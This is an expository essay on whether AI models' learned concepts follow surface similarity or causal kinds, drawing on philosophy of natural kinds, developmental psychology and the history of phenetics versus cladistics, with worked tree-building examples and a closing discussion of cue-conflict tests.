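# Surface similarity and causal kinds in the concepts learned by AI systems

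## What is a concept in a trained model, and what makes a kind causal?

Any system that learns from examples comes to treat some things as alike and others as different. It may group them by how they appear or by the causes that made them what they are. Things with a common cause tend to look alike, so these two groupings usually coincide. Which one the system learned matters mainly when they differ.

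A dolphin looks more like a shark than like a cow, since dolphins and sharks both have a smooth, tapering body and a fin on the back. But dolphins are more closely related to cows. Both are mammals, and their last common ancestor lived far more recently than any ancestor either shares with sharks. Biologists argued for decades over whether to classify living things by resemblance or by descent. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, the learning programs behind image recognition and chatbots. A network that groups dolphins with sharks will tend to predict that dolphins have gills, while one that groups them with cows will tend to predict that they have lungs and produce milk, even if its training data never mentioned either trait.

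### How a model learns from examples

A neural network is one very large formula. As Stabinger, Peer and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020), its building block is a unit called a neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function:

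$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. For an image, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. Training uses examples with known answers, such as photographs labeled with the animal's name. Nobody tells the network what a fin is. The network produces an output for each example, and a loss function scores how far that output is from the right answer. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the score, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more examples.

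If every error counts equally, the best possible rule for this procedure to learn is to choose the most probable label given the input, $\arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid X=x)$, which does not involve causes. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that ordinary networks therefore exploit a spurious correlation just as much as a cause. One well-known classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The snow was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions.

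A shortcut does not hurt a model's performance under training conditions, so researchers pay close attention to out-of-distribution generalisation, which is performance on data drawn from conditions unlike those of training. The difference in conditions can be small. Stabinger and colleagues cite work on MRI scans in which a different tissue contrast was enough to make a network generalise much worse.

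### Embeddings, and three ways of having a concept

Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations. When researchers use such a list to represent the network's input, they call it an embedding. Distances between embeddings are easy to compute, so researchers can see which inputs the network places close together.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how they work. Suppose a network represents the dolphin as (9, 3), the shark as (9, 0) and the cow as (1, 3). The straight-line distance from dolphin to shark is $\sqrt{(9-9)^2+(3-0)^2}=3$. From dolphin to cow it is $\sqrt{(9-1)^2+(3-3)^2}=8$, so the network places the dolphin closer to the shark than to the cow.

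However, the second number is the same for the dolphin and the cow, and different for the shark. The rule "second number above 1.5" therefore picks out the mammals without error. Researchers look for such rules with a probe, a simple predictor fitted to a model's activations to see what can be read from them. The probe usually computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the embedding and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. This amounts to finding a direction in the embedding space that separates mammals from everything else.

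A model's concept is a grouping that it makes, but people who say a network has the concept "mammal" may mean different things. They may mean that the network outputs "mammal" for dolphins and cows but not for sharks, that mammals lie near one another in the embedding, or that a probe can find a direction that separates mammals from other animals. In the toy network, the distances between animals mostly reflect how they look, although a probe can find a direction that separates them by descent. The network's output depends on which numbers the last layer uses. Two researchers could therefore correctly report opposite findings about this network because they measured different things.

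Freiesleben requires more than any one of these measurements provides. Part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or altering it takes away what the concept contributes to the model's predictions. A part that represented addition would be active whenever the network added, and the network could not add without it. A successful probe meets at most the first condition, because it shows that information can be read from the network but not whether the network uses it.

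### Surface features and causal kinds

A surface feature is a property that can be read directly from the input, such as colour or texture in a picture, wording in a text, or letter frequencies in a stretch of DNA. Whether a feature is a surface feature therefore depends on the model's input. A dolphin's fin is a surface feature for a network that is given photographs, but not for one that is given DNA.

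A causal kind is a group whose members share properties because those properties have a common origin or mechanism. Gold is a causal kind because its atoms all have 79 protons, and its colour, density and melting behaviour follow from that. Fool's gold has a similar colour but few of gold's other properties. The name "jade" covers two distinct minerals that people took for one because they look alike.

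Stabinger and colleagues use the term perceptual concept for a group based on physical similarity, and observe that convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, are suited to learning such concepts. These networks sort images by statistical regularities among image patterns. Concluding that such a network can only group by similarity and never by kind would require assuming that "similarity" names one definite relation, which a network either follows or does not.

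### Similar in what respect?

In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of "Seven Strictures on Similarity", the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (2020) argues that the obvious definitions of similarity fail. If two things are similar when they have some property in common, everything is similar to everything. If they must have all properties in common, nothing is similar to anything else. Counting shared properties doesn't help if membership of any class is a property, because every pair then shares the same number. In a universe of three objects, each pair shares exactly two properties: belonging to the class of those two, and belonging to the class of all three. With $n$ objects, each pair shares $2^{n-2}$.

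In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a result of the same form, called the ugly duckling theorem after its conclusion that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The dolphin, the shark and the cow can illustrate it with two traits, having fins and suckling young. The dolphin has both traits, the shark only has fins, and the cow only suckles its young. So far the shark and the cow seem the least alike, since they agree on neither trait. But combining the traits with "and", "or" and "not" gives further properties, which together pick out all eight possible groupings of the three animals, including the empty group.

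| Group | Property that picks it out | Dolphin and shark | Dolphin and cow | Shark and cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | fins and no fins | agree | agree | agree |
| dolphin | fins and milk | differ | differ | agree |
| shark | fins, no milk | differ | agree | differ |
| cow | milk, no fins | agree | differ | differ |
| dolphin, shark | fins | agree | differ | differ |
| dolphin, cow | milk | differ | agree | differ |
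| shark, cow | exactly one of fins and milk | differ | differ | agree |
| all three | fins or milk | agree | agree | agree |

Each pair agrees on four of the eight groups. In general, among all the groups that can be formed from $n$ objects, a quarter contain both members of a given pair, a quarter contain neither, and half contain exactly one. So any two distinct objects agree on half the groups.

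The property "exactly one of fins and milk" is silly, but logic alone cannot show this or justify excluding the property. If we take that property and "fins" as the two basic traits, "suckles its young" becomes the contrived compound, because it holds of animals with exactly one of the two. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) put the theorem in the same family as Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented colour word that applies to things examined before some date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald seen so far has been grue as well as green.

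Things can still be classified by similarity, but only after a choice of which properties count and how much. In a neural network, the architecture, training data and loss function determine that choice, whether or not anybody thought about it. Goodman argued that when psychologists map colours and tones from people's judgments in the laboratory, the maps create a measure of similarity at least as much as they record one. The same caution applies to distances in an embedding.

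Goodman's example of three discs shows why the items in a tight embedding cluster may all resemble each other without sharing any single property. One disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and the third is half yellow and half red. Every pair has a colour in common, but no colour appears on all three.

Goodman argued that counting only the important properties does not settle how similar things are, because which properties are important depends on the occasion. A pilot sorts luggage by weight and its owner by destination. Suppose one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured red with vegetable dye. The first two look the most alike because both liquids are colourless, but to someone who is thirsty, the first and third are the most alike.

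### Quine, Boyd and what holds a kind together

The glasses can also support a less sceptical conclusion, since someone who groups them by chemistry rather than colour will predict what happens to the drinker. The philosopher W. V. Quine reached roughly this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), he began by asking why a green emerald supports the prediction that the next one will be green, when the same emerald is also grue. His answer was that green emeralds really are more similar to one another than grue ones are, and that inference works when it follows real similarities.

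Quine thought people can recognise natural kinds to some extent because natural selection favoured ancestors whose sense of similarity led to good predictions. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he described the growth of science as a move "away from the immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" towards standards set by theory. Things of one colour look alike to everyone, for example, but physicists find nothing deep that they share. A mature science eventually replaces the general notion of similarity with something more specific. Zoologists, for example, can ask how recently two animals' last common ancestor lived instead of how similar the animals are.

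Quine, however, counted any set whose members share a natural property as a kind, so all positively charged objects form one, from a uranium nucleus to a wool jumper rubbed with a balloon. This definition leaves out what makes kinds so useful to a learner, which is that knowing a thing's kind can reveal many of its other properties. A learner who knows that an animal is a giraffe can infer its diet, gestation period and approximate lifespan, but can infer much less about an object from knowing that it is positively charged.

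Richard Boyd explains this bundling by treating a kind as a homeostatic property cluster, a family of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, so that departures from the cluster tend not to last. Many philosophers of science now accept some form of this account. The mechanism may lie inside the members, as genes and growth do, or outside them, as an ecological niche does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of *Riftia pachyptila*, a worm that lives at hot vents on the ocean floor. It has no gut and lives off bacteria inside its body, so a worm that lacks anything the bacteria need will die, and this keeps the worm's properties occurring together.

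On this view, no single property has to be essential. A mutant may lack any one of the properties and still belong to the kind, and the kind's boundaries can be vague. The mechanism may also produce regular differences among members, which is why a caterpillar and a butterfly can belong to the same species despite looking different.

Boyd's critics object to the role of the mechanism in his account. Carl Craver objected that human convention helps decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same type. If so, kinds on Boyd's account still depend partly on human interests. Matthew Slater proposed dropping the mechanism, arguing that a kind is fit for prediction because its properties stay together, whatever the reason. Slater's version seems to be enough for a model whose inputs never change character, since such a model needs only a stable correlation.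 But the correlation alone doesn't show how far that stability extends. Wolves reliably appeared with snow in one set of photographs, though being a wolf doesn't cause snow to be in the background. The same inheritance and way of life produce both wolves and their sharp teeth, which gives a reason to expect the two together in photographs from anywhere.

### Kinds by origin and kinds by mechanism

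Causes can unite a group in more than one way. Mammals are a kind by origin. An animal is a mammal because of its place in a line of descent, and mammals have milk and hair because their ancestors had them. *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* makes this point about species, arguing that no internal feature of an organism, genetic or bodily, can define its species, because other members have, or may evolve, different features. Such features help biologists recognise a species but do not make an organism a member of it.

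Winged animals are a kind defined by mechanism or function. Bats, birds and insects evolved wings separately, and their wings are alike because anything that flies has to meet the same physical demands of moving through air. Predators are an even looser kind defined in this way. A spider, an owl and a shark look very different, but all three will suffer if their prey disappears.

These groupings cut across each other, and the grouping by descent is not the only real one. The philosopher John Dupré has argued that the world supports many such classifications, each legitimate for some purpose. Florists, for example, count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, though neither belongs to the botanical genus *Lilium*. This doesn't make every classification equally good, because only some of them help answer a given question.

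Whether a grouping is superficial depends on what one wants to know. Grouping dolphins with sharks is superficial for explaining how they feed their young, but causal for explaining how they move through water with so little drag, because the body shape they share reduces drag. A researcher who finds this grouping in a network needs to know what someone wants the network to predict before calling it shallow.

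### How children and adults choose

Psychologists have studied how people make the same choice by using examples in which appearance and kind conflict. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) showed four-year-olds twenty sets of three pictures. In one set, an experimenter pointed to a tropical fish and said that this fish stays underwater to breathe, then to a dolphin that "pops above the water to breathe". The third picture was of a shark, which looks like the dolphin, but the experimenter called it a fish. The children had to say how it breathes. A separate group of adults had confirmed that the look-alikes were more similar in appearance, rating them 5.49 out of 7 for similarity and the pairs from the same category 2.46.

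| Task | Answers that followed the category |
|---|---|
| Adults, looks against category | 86% |
| Four-year-olds, looks against category | 68% |
| Four-year-olds, looks and category agree | 88% |
| Four-year-olds, no information given beforehand | 53% |
| Children, category conveyed by a different word ("bunny" for "rabbit") or a broader one | 63% |
| Four-year-olds, properties that depend on looks, such as weight | 49% |

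The children chose by category more often than the 50% expected by chance, though less often than the adults did. Of the 19 children in the main conflict condition, 37% consistently chose by category and none consistently chose by appearance. The result with different words rules out the explanation that the children were merely matching sounds.

The last row is relevant to the earlier point about questions. Children were asked whether the shark weighs 20 pounds like the tropical fish or 100 pounds like the dolphin. Size is the sensible guide here, and the children showed no overall preference for the category. Of the 20 children, four consistently went by appearance, four consistently went by category even though it didn't help, and twelve showed no consistent preference. Some four-year-olds had begun to work out which properties go with kind and which go with appearance.

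Frank Keil's transformation studies of 1989 tested whether children think that changing a thing's surface features changes its kind. In the version that the video journal JoVE describes, a raccoon is made black with a white stripe and given implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. Children of all ages accepted that a transformed artefact, such as a tyre made into a shoe, had become something else. But kindergarten children tended to say that the animal had become a skunk, while fourth-graders tended to say that it was still a raccoon.

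Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, repeated the procedure with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, and also asked what the animal's babies would look like. The seven-year-olds usually answered that the animal had changed and that its babies would look like the new version. The older groups often said that it had not changed and would have babies of the original sort. They did so as readily for the hoatzin, an unfamiliar bird that climbs trees with its wings, as for the raccoon, so they were not simply recalling facts about raccoons. Some participants said that the animal had become a skunk but would have raccoon babies, an answer the design had not anticipated. They used appearance to judge what the animal was and origin to judge what its babies would be.

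The ages differ across studies. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025), a review of four decades of this work, puts the raccoon judgment at seven or eight, earlier than Asplin's small sample would suggest. It also reports that four- and five-year-olds already reject more drastic changes, such as a porcupine becoming a cactus because it was made to look like one. Gelman notes that an adult supplied the category name in the 1986 experiments, and that children who have to sort things by themselves more often rely on superficial cues such as shape. The four-year-olds therefore showed only that they knew how to use a category once somebody had told them which one applied.

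The human habit of looking for hidden causes is not always right either. Psychologists call it essentialism, the belief that members of a category share some inner nature that makes them what they are, and Gelman classes it as a bias. People extend it to groups that have no such nature. For example, most Americans in one survey agreed with the false claim that two people of the same race will always be more genetically similar than two people of different races. A model that reproduced human judgments perfectly would also reproduce this error.

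## What did biologists learn from the dispute over overall similarity and shared descent?

Systematists are biologists who work out how living things are related and sort them into named groups. From the mid-1960s until the 1980s, they argued over whether those groups should be based on shared descent or on overall similarity, which is resemblance computed over many traits, with no trait given extra weight in advance. The philosopher David Hull titled a chapter about them "Systematists at War", and historians now call the dispute the Systematist Wars.

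Systematists were in much the same position as someone who studies a trained model today. They could measure how organisms looked, and many of them wanted to recover a history that nobody could observe. They eventually worked out, partly with mathematics, when they could correctly infer that history from resemblance.

O'Hara (1993), in *phenetics vs cladistics vs evol. class*, points out that much of the confusion came from failing to separate two tasks. One is to infer the tree of descent, and the other is to decide which groups in a given tree deserve names. Two biologists can agree completely about the tree and still classify the same animals differently.

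### Goldfish, lungfish and cow

In O'Hara's example, a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a goldfish, because the line leading to goldfish split off before the ancestors of lungfish and cows separated. Yet most people would group lungfish, which are freshwater fish that can breathe air, with goldfish.

An ancestor and all its descendants make up a clade, which biologists also call a monophyletic group. The clade that began with the last common ancestor of lungfish and cows includes frogs, birds and people but not goldfish. The traditional class of fishes, Pisces, is not a clade because it excludes cows, which descend from every common ancestor of goldfish and lungfish.

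Goldfish and lungfish look alike because both kept the scales, gills and fins of the ancestor they share with cows, while the cow's lineage lost them. These ancestral similarities show only that the two lineages stayed the same in some respects, so they are not evidence that lungfish are more closely related to goldfish than to cows.

Shared derived traits are the evidence for grouping the lungfish with the cow. Such a trait arose in a group's common ancestor and sets the group apart from its relatives. For example, a single bone connects each of a lungfish's paired fins to its body, and this bone corresponds to the upper bone of a cow's leg. A goldfish's paired fins attach through several small bones instead.

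Biologists generally think that the common ancestor of the lungfish, the cow and the goldfish already had lungs, and that the goldfish's swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that keeps it afloat, is a modified lung. If so, the lungs that the lungfish and the cow share are one more ancestral similarity, and are no better as evidence than the others. Biologists can be wrong about whether a trait is derived, because that depends on the trait's history.

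If a dolphin replaces the cow, the tree keeps its shape, but the dolphin has a fishlike body and back fin. Its ancestors walked on land, so its lineage must have evolved these features anew. Similarity that arises separately in different lineages is called convergence. Overall similarity counts convergent and ancestral traits along with the derived traits that reveal descent, and the derived traits may not outweigh the others.

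### The case for each school

Evolutionary taxonomy was the established approach when the dispute began. Its best-known advocates, the zoologists Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson, wanted a classification to reflect both descent and how much each lineage had changed. They could accept that lungfish are more closely related to cows than to goldfish and still group lungfish with goldfish, because the cow's lineage had changed so much.

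Mayr's main example was the crocodile, which is more closely related to birds than to lizards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021) explains that Mayr still grouped crocodiles with lizards as reptiles, because birds share a cluster of adaptations that sets them apart. The best argument for this grouping is that the order of branching leaves out useful information. Someone who knows only that crocodiles are reptiles in Mayr's sense will correctly guess that they have no feathers and rely on the sun for warmth, but may wrongly guess that they have a three-chambered heart like a lizard's, when they have four chambers, like birds. Mayr had no explicit rule for how much a lineage had to change before it was given its own group, and relied on the judgment of experts.

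The pheneticists objected to that reliance. The microbiologist Peter Sneath and the statistician Robert Sokal proposed an alternative in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963). A pheneticist measures as many traits as possible, gives them equal weight, computes how similar each pair of organisms is, and groups the organisms by a fixed procedure. *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees* (Kranke, 2024) gives the example of a 1970 study in which Gary Schnell took 51 skeletal measurements of gulls and clustered the birds by computer. The resulting tree diagram, called a phenogram, showed how similar the birds were but not their ancestry.

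Phenetics has a strong argument in its favour. Biologists can measure similarity directly, but they have to infer common descent in the distant past from traits, so a classification by descent will contain any mistakes in that inference. Sokal and Sneath also wanted results that another scientist could reproduce from the same data. They called judgments about which traits reveal ancestry "incompatible with our stated aim of objectivity and repeatability" (quoted in Haber 2008, *Phylogenetic Inference*), at least until someone found an objective way to make them. They also expected groups whose members share many traits to be useful for predicting other traits.

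They also suspected the rival view of circular reasoning, because biologists use traits to infer the tree, then use the tree to decide which traits were derived and which were convergent. The German entomologist Willi Hennig, whose work founded cladistics, called this back-and-forth "reciprocal illumination" and thought it legitimate. It need not be circular as long as different traits can support different trees. If a biologist wrongly treats the dolphin's back fin as evidence of kinship with fish, then milk, hair and the bones of the middle ear will all support grouping it with mammals instead.

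Cladists hold that every named group above the species level should be a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. They therefore count birds as dinosaurs, because birds descend from dinosaurs, and reject Pisces, the traditional group of all fishes. The best argument for this policy is that a clade's members share a history that no other organisms share, which explains why they have traits in common. Pisces has no such history, since everything that happened to the common ancestors of all fishes also happened to the ancestors of cows. Boyd would say that descent is part of the mechanism that keeps a clade's properties occurring together.

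Cladists also attacked the idea that overall similarity is objective. The pheneticists' procedure was repeatable once somebody had chosen the traits, but, as Watanabe's theorem shows, similarity alone cannot settle that choice. Cladists had a theory for deciding which similarities to count. Kranke's example is a 1985 study of fairy shrimps, in which two species have a rounded appendage on the front of the head and seven others have a two-lobed one. A pheneticist would have counted both forms equally. To a cladist, the rounded form is evidence that the two species belong together because it is the novelty. The other seven inherited the two-lobed form from the ancestor of all nine, so sharing it is no evidence that they form a group.

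Researchers who cluster a neural network's embeddings are doing something close to phenetics, except that training has already weighted the traits. They would therefore benefit from knowing how clustering by similarity can go wrong.

### A tree that similarity gets wrong

Suppose that the true tree of four species joins A with B and C with D. The lineages leading to B and D have changed five times as much as those leading to A and C. The numbers give the amount of change along each branch:

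```
A -- 1 --+         +-- 1 -- C
         |--- 1 ---|
B -- 5 --+         +-- 5 -- D
```

The distance between two species is the total length of the path between them. From A to D, for example, it is 1 + 1 + 5 = 7.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0 |

Schnell clustered the gulls with UPGMA ("unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean"). This method joins the two closest items into a single cluster, then calculates the cluster's distance to any other item as the average of its members' distances to that item. It repeats these steps until everything is in one tree.

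The smallest distance is 3, so UPGMA joins A with C. The average distance from this pair to B is (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5, and to D it is (7 + 6)/2 = 6.5. B and D are 11 apart, so one of them joins the pair next and the other joins last. Either way, the tree groups A with C instead of with its true partner, B.

Grouping A with C is the same mistake as grouping the lungfish with the goldfish. A and C are close because neither has changed much, and the same is true of the two fish. B is a close relative of A that has changed a great deal, as the cow is of the lungfish. The distances contain no measurement error, so more data would not help.

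UPGMA finds the true tree if all lineages change at the same rate, because the distance between two species then depends only on how long ago they parted. For instance, if all four outer branches had length 3, A and B would be 6 apart, as would C and D, and every other pair would be 7 apart, so UPGMA would join the right pairs. Mathematicians call such distances ultrametric, and a simple test for them is that among any three species, the two largest distances must be equal. In the table, the distances among A, B and C are 3, 6 and 7, so we can tell from the data alone that the rates were unequal.

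The assumption of equal rates has some basis. In the 1960s Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling proposed the molecular clock, the idea that proteins change at a roughly steady rate. They counted 18 differences between the human and horse versions of one chain of the blood protein haemoglobin, and two between the human and gorilla versions. From this they inferred that the human and horse lineages split nine times as long ago as the human and gorilla lineages. When such a clock holds, the most similar species are the closest relatives, so a pheneticist and a cladist will draw the same tree.

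### Finding the tree without a clock

The same six distances are enough to recover the true tree. There are three ways to divide four species into two pairs. For each way, add the distance within one pair to the distance within the other:

- AB + CD = 6 + 6 = 12
- AC + BD = 3 + 11 = 14
- AD + BC = 7 + 7 = 14

The four-point rule is to choose the division with the smallest sum, which here gives the true tree. To see why it works, call the outer branches $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ and the middle branch $m$. The paths from A to B and from C to D cover each outer branch once and never cross the middle. Under either of the other divisions, the two paths also cover each outer branch once, but both of them cross the middle:

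$$AB + CD = a+b+c+d, \qquad AC + BD = AD + BC = a+b+c+d+2m$$

The outer branches add the same total length to all three sums, so unequal outer branches don't affect the differences between the sums. The two larger sums exceed the smallest by twice the length of the middle branch, so that length is (14 − 12)/2 = 1.

A method called neighbor-joining, which Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei published in 1987, extends this approach to any number of species. It corrects each distance for how far the two species are from everything else. With $n$ species, let $r_i$ be the sum of all distances from species $i$. The method joins the pair with the lowest value of

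$$Q_{ij} = (n-2)\,d_{ij} - r_i - r_j$$

In the example, the sums are 16 for A and C and 24 for B and D. AB and CD each score 2 × 6 − 16 − 24 = −28. AC scores 2 × 3 − 16 − 16 = −26, as do the three remaining pairs. A and C are close to each other, but their closeness counts for less because they are fairly close to everything.

These two methods need no clock, but they require additive distances, meaning that each distance equals the sum of the branch lengths along a path in some tree. Raw counts of differences are usually not additive. A letter in a DNA sequence may change twice, and the second change hides the first. Because DNA has only four letters, even unrelated sequences match at about a quarter of their positions by chance. Both effects shrink the largest distances the most.

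This shrinkage can reverse the answer. Suppose one unit of branch length in the example stands for 0.2 changes per position in a DNA sequence, and every letter is equally likely to change into every other. A and C will then differ at 41.3% of positions, A and B at 59.9%, C and D at 59.9%, and B and D at 71.0%. The sum for the true tree is now 119.8 and the sum for the tree that joins A with C and B with D is only 112.3, so the four-point rule gives the wrong tree.

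The remedy is to estimate the hidden changes. Under the assumptions just described, which biologists call the Jukes–Cantor model, a proportion $p$ of differing positions corresponds to a true distance of

$$d = -\tfrac{3}{4}\ln\left(1-\tfrac{4}{3}p\right)$$

Converting the percentages in this way restores the original distances, which give the right tree. The pheneticists were right that one can measure similarity without knowing any history, but inferring a tree of descent from it requires assumptions about how change happens. UPGMA assumes equal rates of change, and the other methods rely on a model of hidden changes.

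### Shared traits can mislead too

Cladists used parsimony instead of distances. Parsimony is the rule of choosing the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes to explain the traits seen today. Suppose that A and B have one form of a trait and C and D have another. A single change on the middle branch can explain this if the tree pairs A with B, but any other pairing needs two changes. A trait that differs in only one species needs one change on every tree, so it can't help to choose between them. With four species and two forms of each trait, parsimony therefore chooses the pairing supported by the most traits that split the species two against two.

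In Felsenstein (1978), *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, the geneticist Joseph Felsenstein asked whether this vote is sure to come out right as the number of traits grows. Statisticians call a method with that property consistent. His model gives every trait two forms and lets it switch in either direction. On the tree above, with his labels changed to match, a trait switches with probability $P$ along each of the two long branches, to B and D, and with probability $Q$ along each of the other three. He proved that if $Q$ is below one half, parsimony is consistent only when

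$$P^2 \le Q(1-Q)$$

When $P^2$ is larger than that, parsimony becomes more and more certain to give the wrong tree as data accumulate. Take $P = 0.4$ and $Q = 0.1$. Then $P^2$ is 0.16 and $Q(1-Q)$ is only 0.09, so the condition fails. Felsenstein's formulas give these frequencies:

| Species that match | Tree the trait supports | Share of all traits |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | the true tree | 6.8% |
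| A with C, B with D | a wrong tree | 12.4% |
| A with D, B with C | another wrong tree | 5.2% |

The remaining traits fit all three trees equally well. In a sample of 100 traits, about 7 favor the true tree and about 12 favor the leading wrong tree, so the true tree might still come out ahead by chance. In a sample of 10,000, the expected numbers are about 680 and 1,240, and the true tree will almost never come out ahead.

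The reason is convergence. A trait has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of switching on both long branches, but only a 0.1 chance of switching on the middle branch, where a switch would mark off the true pairs. B and D therefore often end up alike by coincidence, and parsimony groups them together. Biologists call this error long-branch attraction. UPGMA produced the same wrong division, but because A and C had stayed alike.

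Parsimony can fail even when change is rare. With $Q = 0.01$ and $P = 0.1$, it still fails, though only just. Whether it fails depends on how unequal the branches are compared with how fast the traits change. If the traits in the main example changed a tenth as often, so that $P = 0.04$ and $Q = 0.01$, parsimony would be consistent, even though a switch would still be four times as likely on the long branches as on the short ones. Slowly changing traits are safer because they rarely undergo the same change twice.

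This result doesn't refute Hennig's principle, because a trait that arose separately in B and D only looks like a shared derived trait. But the principle of using real shared derived traits is not much help if biologists' method for recognising them fails, and counting changes can fail even with unlimited data.

Felsenstein preferred maximum likelihood. A biologist writes down a model of how traits change, computes how probable the observed data would be on each possible tree with the best-fitting branch lengths, and chooses the tree that makes the data most probable. This method is consistent for his examples because the calculation allows for coincidental changes on long branches. The traits did contain the information about descent, since correcting their differences for hidden switches and applying the four-point rule gives a sum of 1.83 for the true pairing and 2.06 for each of the others.

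Many cladists rejected this solution. Haber describes how they had defended parsimony by appealing to Karl Popper's view that scientists should propose bold hypotheses and try to refute them. They considered the most parsimonious tree to be the hypothesis that had best survived testing so far. James Farris, a leading cladist, objected in 1983 that the statistical approach required biologists to know "in great detail how evolution has proceeded" before they could study it.

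Felsenstein had already conceded part of this. He wrote that likelihood needs a model "which we can believe", that biologists will hardly ever have one, and that real traits violate his own model's assumptions that traits are independent and all change with the same probabilities. He also allowed that readers might find the conditions under which parsimony fails so extreme that they would trust it more. But Farris's objection applies to parsimony too. Parsimony works when coincidental changes are rare enough, which is an assumption about how evolution has proceeded, and leaving it unstated makes it harder to check. Long-branch attraction is also a problem for the appeal to Popper, because in Felsenstein's case more testing makes biologists more likely to reject the true tree.

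### Who won?

The cladists are usually said to have won the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely agrees about which groups to name, since biologists who name a group above the species level now nearly always mean a clade. Felsenstein instead thinks the dispute ended because biologists stopped caring much about classification once they could work with evolutionary trees directly. He calls this position the "It-Doesn't-Matter-Very-Much school".

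Kranke argues that neither side won, because the methods that now dominate came largely from outside the dispute. In the 1960s a separate group of researchers, who wanted to study how molecules evolve, began to build evolutionary trees from molecular data. The physical chemist Margaret Dayhoff and the mathematician Richard Eck published the first such tree made by computer in 1966, and the biochemists Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash followed in 1967. These researchers had no training in taxonomy, and most did not know about the systematists' dispute.

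The molecular sequences that Fitch and Margoliash used come in discrete units that a computer can compare, and they exist for every organism, even those with hardly any fossils, such as bacteria. Many changes in these sequences don't affect survival, so natural selection is less likely to produce convergence. Fitch and Margoliash's tree placed turtles closer to birds than to snakes. They regarded this placement as an anomaly, but most later molecular studies, including the largest, have supported it.

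When automatic sequencing made molecular data plentiful in the 1980s, systematists adopted molecular methods, which included tools from both schools. Textbooks on building trees of descent still teach UPGMA, although its original users insisted that their diagrams did not show descent. The algorithm is the same, but biologists now read the result as a family tree, provided that rates of change are roughly constant. They also still use cladograms to show the order of branching but not the amount of change. Likelihood methods are now the most common. Researchers still use parsimony too, though many treat it as a fallback for when likelihood would take too much computing.

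The schools were never as separate as their arguments suggested. Sokal, the leading pheneticist, also co-wrote the first published parsimony algorithm, in 1965. He and Sneath thought that trying to infer descent was reasonable, but that descent was a poor basis for classification. In the 1970s, some cladists came to insist that a cladogram shows only a pattern of traits, and that inferring history from it takes a further step. Few systematists of any school supported statistical methods early on, and Felsenstein (2001) writes in *The Troubled Growth of Statistical Phylogenetics* that the statistical inference of trees "almost didn't happen".

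Kranke's account and the story of a cladist victory are compatible if they answer different questions. Hennig's view of what a group should be prevailed. To find the groups, biologists ended up using the explicit, repeatable calculations that pheneticists wanted, but added a model of evolution. Sneath and Sokal themselves wrote in 1973 that the algorithms in the two kinds of analysis were often the same, and that the important difference lay in the assumptions behind them and the conclusions drawn from them. Lindell Bromham warns in a textbook, quoted by Kranke, that a tree made from distances merely displays similarities and differences. A computer can draw such a tree from any table of distances, including distances between a model's embeddings, whether or not they result from descent.

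## How can one tell which of the two a model's concept follows?

Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 photographs of animals. In 950, the animal looks like others of its kind, and in the other 50 it looks like a different kind, as a dolphin looks like a fish. A model that goes only by looks gets the 950 right and the 50 wrong, so it scores 95%. A model that tracks kind but makes random errors on 5% of the photographs also scores 95%. Testing on ten times as many photographs of the same mix would not distinguish them. On the 50 misleading photographs alone, however, the first model scores 0% and the second about 95%.

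### Conflict tests

A conflict test uses only items for which appearance and kind suggest different answers. Researchers can find such items in nature or build their own. Unfamiliar items make a better test, because a model may have learned a famous exception, such as the dolphin, by rote.

Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built the best-known set of images with conflicting cues, using software that repaints one photograph in the texture of another. One picture has the outline of a keyboard and the surface of an elephant. A network's shape bias is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ is the number that match the texture. Shape and texture are both surface features, so this test does not show whether a concept follows surface similarity or causal kind, but a test of that question can use the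 same logic.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found several problems with this score. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%, though the first recognises far less. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When convolutional networks could give any answer they had been trained to give, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% on average. When the researchers counted only the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. On these averages, shape bias rises from 16% to 40% for the same networks.

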